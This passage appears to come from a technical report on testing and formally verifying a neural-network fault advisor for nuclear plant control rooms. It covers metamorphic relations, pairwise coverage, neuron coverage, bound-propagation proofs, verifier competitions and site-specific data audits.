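Suppose the example advisor also shows which of two identical steam generators, A or B, has the leaking tube. If every signal from A is swapped with the corresponding signal from B in the readings from a leak in A, the advisor must change its answer from A to B. If it gives A a score of 0.81 before the swap but B only 0.58 after it, the panel changes from a diagnosis to "unknown" and the advisor fails the test. A likely cause is that most of the 500 simulated leaks were in A.

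The tester did not need to know whether the original record really showed a leak in A. If it showed something else, both answers might be wrong, but they should still have matched. The test therefore works on ordinary, unlabelled plant recordings, and one relation can be used for millions of automatically generated tests. The table lists this relation and three others that would suit the example advisor.

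| Change to the readings | What the advisor must do | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the signals of generators A and B | Name the other generator | Unbalanced training records |
| Move every signal by less than its instrument's error | Not switch from one named event to another | Excessive sensitivity |
| Raise exhaust radiation during a tube leak | Not lower the tube leak's score | A learned pattern that contradicts the physics |
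| Set the exhaust monitor to its normal reading during a tube leak | Keep its diagnosis or answer "unknown" | Reliance on one instrument |

The last relation would expose the dead-monitor fault, provided somebody thought to write it.

Any advisor that gives different answers to different readings has a boundary somewhere between them, where a tiny sensor change alters the answer. The second relation therefore can't forbid every such change. With a threshold of 0.7, a score that slips from 0.701 to 0.699 acceptably turns a diagnosis into "unknown". A switch from one named event to another is much more serious. The scores add up to 1, so the old diagnosis would have to fall from at least 0.7 to 0.3 or less while the new one rose to at least 0.7. If a change smaller than the instruments' own error can cause that, the network is far too sensitive at that point. Testers can try thousands of small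 changes around a record, but only a mathematical proof over a whole region of inputs, the subject of the next section, can show that none of the untried changes there causes such a switch.

Relations can themselves be wrong. In many pressurized water reactors, the pressurizer connects to only one coolant loop, so two generators of identical design do not have perfectly symmetrical surroundings, and a small difference in score after the exchange may be correct. Testers have to decide beforehand how much difference to allow and in which plant states the relation holds. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), a paper on learned stand-ins for scientific simulations, gives a separate verdict to tests that are not valid in the model's domain, so they don't count as faults.

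The same work gives some evidence on which relations find which faults. It applied several relations to ten deliberately faulty versions of a model. Relations about continuity (a small change in the input gives a small change in the output) responded to errors in boundary conditions and data scaling. Relations about symmetry responded to errors in the physical quantities or in how the model's parts were connected. Renumbering the model's nodes, which should not change its output, exposed none of the ten faults because none of them depended on the numbering. Passing the renumbering test, however many times, would therefore have given no evidence that the model was free of these faults. Ten seeded faults are few, and the work presents the pattern as suggestive.

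Choosing relations is therefore the main task in metamorphic testing. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that the method's effectiveness depends on their quality. *NOETHER* (2026) proposes a framework for deriving them from the mathematics of the operations involved, which might make the choice depend less on what an engineer happens to think of. For a control room, I expect experienced operators to be at least as good a source, since they know which symptoms occur together.

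An advisor can satisfy all four relations in the table and still be wrong. One that answered "unknown" to everything would satisfy them. So would one that always named the letdown line leak, because it would never switch events, name a generator or diagnose a tube leak. More plausibly, if the simulator made every tube leak look like some other event, an advisor trained on it could repeat the error in both generators and at every leak size. *Gimitest* describes metamorphic relations as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Testers also need cases with known answers, varied enough to cover the whole operating domain.

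### Testing completeness by covering situations

Nobody can test every set of readings, so testers divide them into classes. For an expert system, Preece describes the ideal class as a set of inputs that the system should treat alike and does treat alike. All the cases of one disease that trigger the same rules in a medical program would form such a class, and one test could represent them all. Testers of a learned advisor can still write down which situations it should treat alike, such as small tube leaks at full power. But they have no list of triggered rules to show that it does, so they need several tests in each class, and even then they can't be sure that it treats the whole class alike.

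A sensible test plan starts with the events and their severities. For the example advisor, 12 events at three severities make 36 classes. Testers should report results for each class separately, because an overall score of 95% could conceal a class in which every answer was wrong. The tests should also cover other conditions, including reactor power, fuel age and whether the exhaust monitor is working, drifting or dead. Failed sensors lie outside the domain that the makers claimed, but the tests should still include a frozen sensor because it can go unnoticed.

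With ten such parameters at three levels each, a single event has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible cases. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because it covers every pair of settings rather than every full combination. Ten parameters form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and each pair has nine combinations of levels (3 × 3), which makes 405 pairs of settings. Each simulator run fixes a level for all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of them. Covering all 405 therefore takes at least nine runs, and about 15 are enough if they are chosen carefully. For all 12 events, that makes about 180 runs.

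Those 180 runs would include every event with a dead exhaust monitor at least once, and the tube leak with a dead monitor at every severity and every power level. The 500 tube leaks used to train the example advisor did not cover these combinations, so a small planned set can test situations that a much larger haphazard one misses.

Pairwise testing assumes that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. It could miss a fault in the example advisor that appears only for a small tube leak at low power with a dead monitor. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters, each with 27 combinations of levels, which makes 3,240 triples. Fifteen runs can cover at most 1,800 of them, leaving at least 44% untested. The assumption seems reasonable for conventional code that branches on a few variables, but weaker for a network, whose first layer mixes all 40 signals in every unit. Testers could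 cover triples for the events with the worst consequences and pairs for the rest. They must also remove combinations that the plant can't physically reach, and testing only three levels of each parameter leaves the readings in between untested.

Completeness also requires the advisor to answer "unknown" when it should. The makers can simulate some events outside the 12, and some cases of two events at once, and count how often the advisor confidently names a single event. They can't cover these cases the way they cover the 405 pairs, because nobody has a list of every event left out. The section on plant-specific evaluation discusses scenarios suited to a particular plant.

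### Measuring coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. If the tests never run a line, they will miss any fault in it. This measure is useless for the example advisor, because any input runs all of its about twenty lines of arithmetic.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this with covering the statements of a program. For networks like the example advisor, the survey defines a unit as covered if at least one test makes its total positive. If the tests activate 96 of the example advisor's 128 middle units, coverage is 75%.

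Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond to a set of tests, depends heavily on the network and on how strongly a unit must respond to count. *DeepXplore* reports that a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, while a set of files for testing malware detectors covered all the units in another. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour in unusual cases remained undiscovered after coverage was complete.

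Full coverage means only that each of the 128 units has been on at least once. Together, the units could form up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A few dozen tests of ordinary leaks might reach full coverage without including a single case with a dead monitor.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage. They found that this tended to expose fewer defects, produce less natural inputs and skew the networks' answers towards particular categories. Their experiments were not on control-room advisors, but they undermine the main reason for using the measure, the expectation that more coverage means better tests. An owner's claim of 100% neuron coverage is therefore very weak evidence of completeness.

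No single measure has replaced it. Researchers have proposed criteria based on how activations are distributed within each layer, on causal links between units, and on surprise, meaning how far a test's activations differ from those of the training records. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field. Work on the older measures continues, for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the newer criteria, which takes account of layers and distributions. For now, a surprise score seems most useful for picking out odd cases to examine more closely, and it is not a sound basis for declaring the testing finished.

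Engineers can judge a set of tests more directly by seeding faults, as SAIC did with its human reviewers. Software engineers call this mutation testing. For the example advisor, engineers could remove every low-power tube leak from the training records, retrain the network, and run the 180 planned tests on the damaged version. If they also damaged the advisor in 19 other ways and the tests exposed 12 of the 20 faults, they would know of eight faults that their tests miss. Retraining such a small network takes little time, but inventing realistic faults is hard, because engineers who never thought of a dead monitor when they collected the training records may not think of one here either.

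## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

A mathematical proof covers every reading in a region, including those that testers did not try. Researchers call this neural-network verification, a narrower sense of "verification" than checking a system against all its requirements. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier.

The engineer first writes down a region of inputs and an output that must never occur in it. Take one recorded tube leak that the example advisor diagnoses correctly. The region could be every set of 40 readings in which each signal lies within its instrument's error of the recorded value. The forbidden output is the letdown leak procedure. For the advisor to give it, the letdown leak must score at least 0.7 and the tube leak at most 0.3. By the formula for the scores, the last layer's total for the letdown leak must then exceed its total for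 the tube leak by at least ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It is therefore enough to prove that, everywhere in the region,

z(letdown) − z(tube) < 0.84

The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, a set of readings that breaks this inequality. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole region.

### Bounding a small network by hand

A network with two inputs, two middle units and one output is small enough to work through on paper. Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, with

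h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is at least 0.15. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
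| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.0 |

These bounds guarantee only that y is at least 0.1, so they don't prove the property. The property is still true, because the lowest value y reaches is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3. The bound is too loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.6.

Splitting the region removes most of this slack. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, then x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is never positive, so h₂ is always 0 and y is at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, then h₁ is at least 0.2, h₂ is at most 0.1, and y is at least 0.3. The two halves cover the whole region, so y is never below 0.2 and the property is proved.

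A verifier can also split on a unit, by analyzing the inputs that switch it on separately from those that leave it off. Here h₁ is on throughout the region, so it needs no split. When h₂ is off, y is at least 0.2. When h₂ is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8, so x₁ is at least 0.5 and y is at least 0.3.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Linear bound propagation keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs, so it doesn't lose track of the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁. Write s for x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Over that range h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.25 × (s + 0.3). Putting the line in place of h₂ gives

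y ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 1.75x₁ − 2.25x₂ + 0.125

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.15, which is just enough to prove the property without a split.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that only computes bounds is incomplete because it returns "unknown" whenever the bounds are too loose. Adding splits makes it complete but takes more computing time. In the worst case, a verifier might have to check 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns of the example advisor's middle units.

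Splitting makes a large difference in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers on a standard set of 186 questions about aircraft advisories. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 92 of the questions. Three tools that also split settled all 186.

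### Aircraft collision advisories

Those questions date from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proved properties of networks far larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. ACAS Xu had used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which its developers wanted to replace with 45 networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 units in six middle layers. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a bad advisory in an encounter that had not been simulated.

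Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit's value temporarily break the max(0, …) rule, corrects the violations one by one, and considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only after repeated corrections have failed. After it had done this for about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. The table gives some of the results, with the total computing time for all the networks in each row.

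| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (a low score is good) | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
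| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row showed the network disagreeing with the lookup table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining the network. Simulations had already shown the disagreement, so the proof attempt confirmed a known fault. The developers had a table that already defined the right advice, but nobody has one for a reactor's abnormal events.

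Reluplex took much longer to check larger regions. Around one chosen input point, it needed six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input value left the advice the same. For changes of up to 0.1, it needed about four hours. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case every known method takes exponentially longer as networks grow.

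### Power grids and plant equipment

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used mathematical proof to check neural networks that could screen operating points for grid operators. Each network labels a combination of generator outputs, and in some cases loads, as safe or unsafe. In the simplest studies, a point is safe if the grid can lose any one line on a given list without overloading the remaining lines or the generators.

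They turned each network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every unit gets a variable r that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For h₂ in the small network above, the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ s, h₂ ≤ s + 0.3(1 − r), h₂ ≤ 0.1r

With r = 0 they force h₂ to be 0, and with r = 1 they force it to equal s. The 0.3 and 0.1 come from the interval bounds in the first table. A commercial solver then looks for the input that comes closest to breaking the property.

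For a test grid with 162 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), the network had 17 inputs and four middle layers of 100 units. The solver had not finished after 50 minutes on a laptop. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then retrained the network with 80% of its weights forced to zero. It remained more than 99% accurate, and the solver finished in 22 seconds. So engineers who expect to need proofs should design the network from the start to make those proofs feasible.

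The solver first found that every generator could move up to 59.4% of the normalised range from zero output before the network labelled any point safe, but this search included points where generation did not match demand. When the solver had to respect the power balance, the figure rose to 65.2%. The nearest point that was really safe lay at 66.2%. The two figures are reasonably close, as the paper says, but the network must label at least one unsafe point between them as safe. The error was plainer on a smaller grid, where one network provably labelled every point in a region safe, but some of those labels were wrong because the region extended slightly beyond the one that was really safe.

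Failed proofs can be used to improve a network. On the smaller grid, adding 1,152 misclassified points found by the solver to the training data raised accuracy on fresh test points from 97.8% to 99.5%. The method can also show that a network is fragile. One network for the 162-bus grid was right on 90.5% of its test points. For another 4.2% of the points, changing the inputs by no more than 0.1% produced a wrong label.

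*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) noted that general verifiers such as the leading tool α,β-CROWN could not be applied directly to many grid questions, which often include physical constraints such as the equations for power flow through the lines. By 2026, the annual verifier competition included networks that predict generator settings for given loads, with the equations for checking grid limits built in.

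In nuclear fusion research, *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tried Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, on networks that model the balance of forces in a magnetically confined plasma. The work shows some interest in proof for future fusion control systems, but it has little bearing on diagnosing faults in a fission plant. The most relevant evidence for a process plant may come from a set of Collins Aerospace networks that estimate the remaining life of mechanical parts from sensor recordings.

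### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs every verifier on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams competed in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025: *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

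| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of mechanical parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 |
| Generator settings for a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 68 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |

Each ACAS Xu question had a time limit of 116 seconds. The three tools that answered them all within that limit succeeded on every question on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017, though they ran on much faster hardware.

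With 7,564 parameters, the example advisor is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so its size alone should not prevent proofs about it. Its 40 inputs are a greater concern, because cutting each of them in half would create 2⁴⁰ pieces, about a trillion. Splitting on units avoids this, and the grid networks have up to 402 inputs. But results on networks with many inputs can make the method look more capable than it is. In the Collins questions about small disturbances, only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs were allowed to vary.

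Size still limits what can be proved about larger advisors, such as ones that process camera images. The competition includes six image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them and could not answer 2,994. One of these networks classified 85.4% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60.3% that the classification was correct and would stay correct if the pixels changed slightly.

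### Errors in the proof itself

A verifier is also a program, and it can have bugs. In 2026 the organisers marked down eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, for at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 such answers, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. SobolBox reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they are a form of testing. An owner who says a network is "verified" should have to say which tool was used and whether its method is sound.

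Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. The linear bound in the hand calculation came out at exactly 0.15, so an error in the last digit could decide whether a verifier accepts the property. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues say that no rule can settle the cases closest to the boundary without considering the software that runs the network.

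Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving the property with a margin larger than any plausible error, running a second verifier built on a different method, or using a tool such as PyRAT, whose developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Researchers are also building verifiers that write out each proof for a separate program to check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

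### What engineers can't state and what proofs leave out

Engineers can't prove that the example advisor recognises every tube leak, because nobody can write out every set of readings that counts as one. They can prove that the diagnosis stays the same within a small region around each of the 500 simulated leaks. But if each reading may vary by 1% of its range in either direction, the 500 regions together cover only about 5 parts in 10⁶⁶ of all combinations of readings. This exaggerates the gap, because most of those combinations are physically impossible, but real leaks will certainly fall outside the regions.

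Larger regions include impossible combinations of sensor readings. A verifier might then report a counterexample in which one sensor shows the pressurizer full and another shows it empty. The grid study could exclude impossible points with one equation for the power balance. A reactor would need many more equations, some of them nonlinear, and a mistake in any one could exclude a state that the plant can reach.

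A property that is easy to state may still be the wrong one to prove. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and found that it could in 35 networks. The developers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

The language for writing properties has been another obstacle. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a comparison between two runs of the same network. The new version can, so engineers should be able to try to prove some metamorphic relations that they could previously only test, such as the rule that higher exhaust radiation must not lower the tube leak's score. Such proofs are harder because the verifier has to handle two copies of the network at once. Reluplex completed a similar proof only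 for small networks.

A proof also takes the network's inputs as given. If its input region assumes a working exhaust monitor, the proof does not apply when the monitor has failed. Nor does it show that good advice leads to a good outcome. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advisories but left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow them avoid collisions. Some verifiers, including CORA, can analyse a network together with a model of the machine it controls, but a learned advisor's output reaches the plant only through a crew, and no one has equations that describe how a crew behaves.

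### Excluding specific dangerous answers

Because of these limits, engineers cannot prove that the advisor is safe, but they can still rule out particular answers that the hazard analysis found dangerous. The ACAS Xu result for an aircraft directly ahead is a good model. It establishes (apart from rounding errors) that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in the stated region, which no number of simulated encounters could have established. It does not establish that the networks give the best advice.

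For the example advisor, engineers could start from a recorded tube leak and let the exhaust monitor take any value from its normal reading to the top of its scale. The other 39 signals may vary within their instruments' error, and the forbidden answer is again the letdown leak. This property is false because the advisor names the letdown leak when the exhaust monitor is dead. Given enough time, a complete verifier would return a counterexample even if the engineers had never thought of a dead monitor. They would only need to have decided that no reading on that one instrument should lead the crew to the wrong procedure.

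A broader version would forbid the letdown leak diagnosis whenever the monitor in the neighbouring building reads normal. That would also forbid the correct diagnosis of a real letdown leak if the building monitor had failed. Operators and engineers would have to decide which mistake is worse before running a verifier. They could also enforce this version with one line of conventional code that checks the monitor before displaying the diagnosis, as runtime monitors do. Proof is more useful for properties that involve many possible readings, such as the stability of a diagnosis under instrument error, because a check on the current readings can't establish them.

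## Evaluating the advisor for one particular plant

Every test and proof described so far starts from a set of readings, usually from a simulator of a typical reactor. The same fault can produce different readings at another reactor, so an advisor that scores well on generic data may do badly there. Nuclear companies had a milder form of this problem in the 1990s. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, outside developers delivered programs with a standard set of test cases, and customers typically ran further cases for their own plants. A learned advisor needs more local testing than those programs did, because both its rules and its test cases come from generic data.

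### How one plant differs from another

The table gives invented but realistic differences between the reactor covered by the example advisor's training records and the reactor where an owner wants to install the advisor. Charging pumps feed water into a reactor's cooling circuit to replace what leaves it.

| What differs | At this plant | Effect on the example advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment line-up | A larger charging pump makes up for a small leak | The pressurizer level barely falls, so the leak looks like normal operation |
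| Set points | The first alarm sounds later | The leak is further along when the advisor starts work |
| Sensor placement | The exhaust monitor sits further down the pipe | Radiation shows up minutes later than in the training records |
| Sensor drift | The building monitor has crept upwards | A tube leak starts to resemble a letdown line leak |
| Fuel cycle | The fuel is nearly spent, so power responds more strongly to water temperature | The same disturbance moves the power reading further |
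| Modifications | The owner has replaced the steam generators | Normal pressures and levels have shifted |
| Local procedures | One procedure covers both leaks | The advisor names a procedure that does not exist here |

A single plant also changes in most of these ways over the years, and two reactors on the same site can differ. The result of an evaluation therefore belongs to one reactor on a stated date. (Changes after installation come up again under monitoring.)

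### Moving a model from simulator to plant, or from unit to unit

*Physical AI* (2026), a work on robots, sorts the gaps between simulation and reality by source, and at least three kinds matter in a control room. In a dynamics gap, the simulated machine behaves differently from the real one. For example, simulated radiation might reach the exhaust monitor too soon. In a distribution gap, training leaves out conditions that occur in use, such as leaks at low power. In an objective gap, the simulator counts something as success that would not be success in real use. A simulator test might pass the example advisor if it ranked the right event first at any point, even though the crew needed the answer before they opened a procedure. Better physics can narrow a dynamics gap but not a distribution or objective gap, so engineers have to find out which kind they have before they spend money on improving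 the physics.

The size of the gap varies widely. *RealPDEBench* (2026) trained the same models of physical systems on simulated data and on real measurements, then tested both versions on the same real measurements. Training on real data improved the relative error by 9.39% to 78.91%, depending on the case. The simulation-trained models did worse even where the simulation used the right physical parameters, and they were much worse at reproducing regular oscillations. The models were not control-room advisors, so these percentages do not apply to one, but the same design can be used to test an advisor because it changes only the source of the training data.

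Comparisons without that control are hard to interpret. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) scored fault detectors on a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels and on a simulated chemical plant with 53. According to the paper, the difference in detection cannot be attributed to simulation, because the two processes also differ.

Moving a model between two real machines causes similar trouble. *Fault Diagnosis of Ship Chilled Water Units* describes older classifiers as failing completely when the operating conditions and sensor layouts of two units do not match. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024) surveys the remedies. In fine-tuning, engineers train a model on a well-documented unit, then train it a little more on records from the new one. Domain adaptation aligns the data from the two units so that a fault looks similar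 in both. Domain generalisation trains the model across many varied conditions, without any data from the new unit.

Published scores after such adaptation can be high. Zio (2025), in *Cross-domain fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plant bearings*, reports about 95% average accuracy at locating bearing faults with 10 to 40 training samples per fault. For grid transformers, *Feature-Weighted MMD-CORAL for Domain Adaptation in Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) reports 85.9% with 30% of the new data set. But no plant can supply ten examples of its own steam generator tube leaks. Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024) studied the problem closest to the example advisor's in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, transferring coolant leak detection from one nuclear plant model to another. They report that detection remained effective even without any examples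 of the accident from the second plant. Both plants were models, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would transfer to a real one. An owner should ask for the scores before and after adaptation, because the first shows how much performance the advisor lost in moving to the new plant.

### Auditing the site's data

The site evaluation starts with the plant's data. Auditors match each of the advisor's 40 inputs to a plant instrument and compare the location, units, range, sampling interval and any smoothing. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Study on a Fault Diagnosis Method for Heterogeneous Chiller Units*, note that data from different machines often differ even in the number of measurements. If this plant has only 38 of the 40 signals, somebody must decide what to feed into the other two inputs. A constant zero would resemble the readings from two failed sensors.

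The auditors then count the abnormal events in the data. Yun, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients* (2026) that nuclear plants have extensive data from steady full power, because they usually run that way. Recording 40 signals once a second for ten years produces more than 12 billion readings. If a plant has two abnormal events a year, those readings cover 20 events, probably with no tube leak among them.

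Each of the 20 recordings also needs a date, because one made before the owner replaced the steam generators does not represent the current plant. Each also needs a label from someone who knows what happened, because the operators' log may give the crew's first guess, which later investigation overturned. The audit should end with a list of the parts of the operating domain for which the site has no data of its own.

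### How NAMAC's developers assessed data coverage

Counting records does not show where a network can extrapolate beyond them. The developers of the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which recommends actions to the operators of advanced reactors, tried to measure this directly. One of NAMAC's networks estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from 12 measurable signals. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, studied that network on simulated accidents at Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor. In these accidents, one of the reactor's two main pumps slows down, and the other may speed up to compensate.

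Their method produces many versions of the network and checks how far they disagree. One way is to train ten networks from different random starting numbers. Where training data are plentiful, all ten have to fit them and so give similar answers. Elsewhere, nothing holds them together. If μₘ is the temperature from version m, μ̄ is the average and M is the number of versions, the disagreement is

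σ = √[ ((μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ_M − μ̄)²) / M ]

A point in time counts as "covered" if σ is below a threshold. Wang and colleagues checked this classification by comparing the network's average output with the simulator's temperature. The dangerous mistake is to classify a point as covered when the error is large.

They trained a simple network on 42 simulated accidents and tested the coverage check on 13 others. They set both thresholds from the training results. These figures are for the version that creates disagreement by switching off units at random.

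| Test accidents | Points with large errors | Caught | Passed as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 more severe than in training | 2,482 | 2,442 | 40 |
| 4 similar to training | 79 | 0 | 79 |
| 3 in which the other pump never speeds up | 3,815 | 3,809 | 6 |
| All 13 | 6,376 | 6,251 | 125 |

The check caught 98% of the large errors overall but none of those in the accidents that most resembled the training data. The harm was small because those 79 errors were all below 5 °C, but the overall rate does not reveal that the check missed every large error in this group.

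Wang and colleagues then turned to more complicated accidents and a network that reads a sequence of past values. With thresholds from training, the version that eventually performed best passed 978 bad points as covered. After tuning it passed three, mostly because the definition of a bad point had changed. Raising the acceptable error to 1.5 °C meant that 2,324 points no longer counted as bad, and this alone cut the 978 to zero. The check was then rejecting 1,805 good points. Raising the threshold for σ reduced these to 86 but let three bad points through.

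An error of 1.5 °C may well be harmless, so the change is defensible. The reported performance is less certain, because the study had only one evaluation set for this network, containing 14 accidents, and appears to have used it both to choose the thresholds and to measure the result. The best threshold was also far above any disagreement seen in training, and Wang and colleagues themselves urge caution about such values. A plant that uses the method should exclude some accidents from tuning and test on those.

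### Choosing the simulator scenarios

A full-scope simulator can stage events that the plant has never had, but someone has to choose which ones. Volume 6 of NUREG/CR-6316, from the 1995 study described earlier, is about that choice. Its team at the contractor SAIC gathered information on 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard for the number or type of scenarios. Companies had used between two and about 3,860 scenarios, and most had used 10 to 70. The team sorted the scenarios into six categories.

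| Category | Source of the scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PLANT | Measurements from operating plants | Scarce outside normal operation; instruments drift and records have gaps |
| TEST | Measurements from an experimental facility | Usually smaller than a real plant |
| BASICS | Textbook physics with a known answer | Too simple for most real situations |
| CODE | Results from software that is already validated | The older software may be wrong too |
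| LICENSING | Accidents that regulations require owners to analyse | Deliberately pessimistic assumptions |
| REGRESSION | Cases that an earlier version has already passed | Draws on the other five, so adds no new kind of evidence |

For new software, the table lists the categories in order of preference, from PLANT to LICENSING, starting with those that most closely represent a real plant. When engineers have made a minor change to an approved program, REGRESSION comes first. The evaluation includes applicable LICENSING cases regardless of what other cases are available.

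For the example advisor, runs on a full-scope simulator fit best under CODE, since they compare one program with another. CODE ranks rather low, although these runs will probably be most of the evidence. LICENSING would supply a complete tube rupture, which is much easier to recognise than the slow leak that might confuse a crew. REGRESSION fits learned advisors badly because it relies on a change leaving most of the program unaltered, while retraining alters every weight. Old cases are still worth rerunning, but they cannot replace new ones.

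SAIC applied the scheme to the two expert systems from the fault-finding experiment. The program that tracked emergency procedures in boiling water reactors got 16 scenarios (six PLANT and ten LICENSING). The program that assessed the safety of pressurized water reactors got 26 (eight PLANT, six BASICS and 12 LICENSING). One of its PLANT cases was the steam generator tube rupture at the Ginna station in January 1982. The scheme determined the categories and a rough number of scenarios, but an experienced nuclear engineer had to choose the cases. The volume gives no results from running them, so it is evidence that the method can produce a sensible list, but not of how many faults such a list would expose.

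Well-documented events were scarce. In 1991, American plants filed about 1,900 event reports, and the regulator sent special teams to investigate just 16 events. Reports by those teams were a prime source of PLANT cases. SAIC's six cases for the boiling water program came from six different stations. That is reasonable for a generic program, but an owner evaluating one reactor should treat a recording from another station as weaker evidence than one from its own.

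### Test results that look better than they are

Suppose the simulator recorded each of the example advisor's 500 tube leaks once a second for five minutes, producing 150,000 sets of readings. If engineers randomly assign 80% of these to training and the rest to testing, then for a test record from 130 seconds into a leak, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains the record from one second earlier or later in the same leak. Because neighboring records are almost identical, the network can score well by memorizing each leak, a problem engineers call data leakage. It might score 99% on this test but only 88% on leaks that were not in its training data (both figures are invented).

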